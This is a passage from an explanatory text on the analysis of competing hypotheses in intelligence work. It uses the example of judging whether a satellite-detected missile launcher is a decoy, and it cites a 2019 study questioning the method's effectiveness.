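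Her conclusion depends on the absence of tracks. If she learns that the ground was frozen when the vehicle would have arrived, the missing tracks are no longer evidence of a decoy, and the chance of a decoy falls from 92% to 67%. She should also be careful about multiplying the effects of the cold engine and the missing support vehicles, because the two often occur together. A crew hiding its launcher might well switch off the engine and send the other vehicles away.

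If she had found a warm engine, tracks and support vehicles instead, she would have been 99% sure of a real launcher. An opponent who expects these checks can heat his decoys, make tracks and park trucks beside them. If he does this perfectly, she should be only 74% sure after seeing the same evidence. But he has to do it for all 100 decoys whenever a satellite might be overhead.

The simplest version of the method, in which the analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, tends to favour decoys. Very little can count against a decoy, because its builder can make it look like anything. If the analyst had thought there was only a 1% chance that the opponent was using decoys, the evidence in the table would make a decoy and an ordinary false alarm about equally likely, at 37% each, but she would still choose the decoy if she only counted contradictions. She can avoid this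 by estimating beforehand how common decoys are, and by deciding what a decoy could not do, such as drive away under its own power.

There is also some doubt about whether the method works in practice. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

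In the launcher example, most of the benefit comes from looking for tracks and heat, not from filling in the table. An agency could therefore get much of that benefit by always collecting evidence on both when the detector reports a launcher, whatever method its analysts use afterwards.
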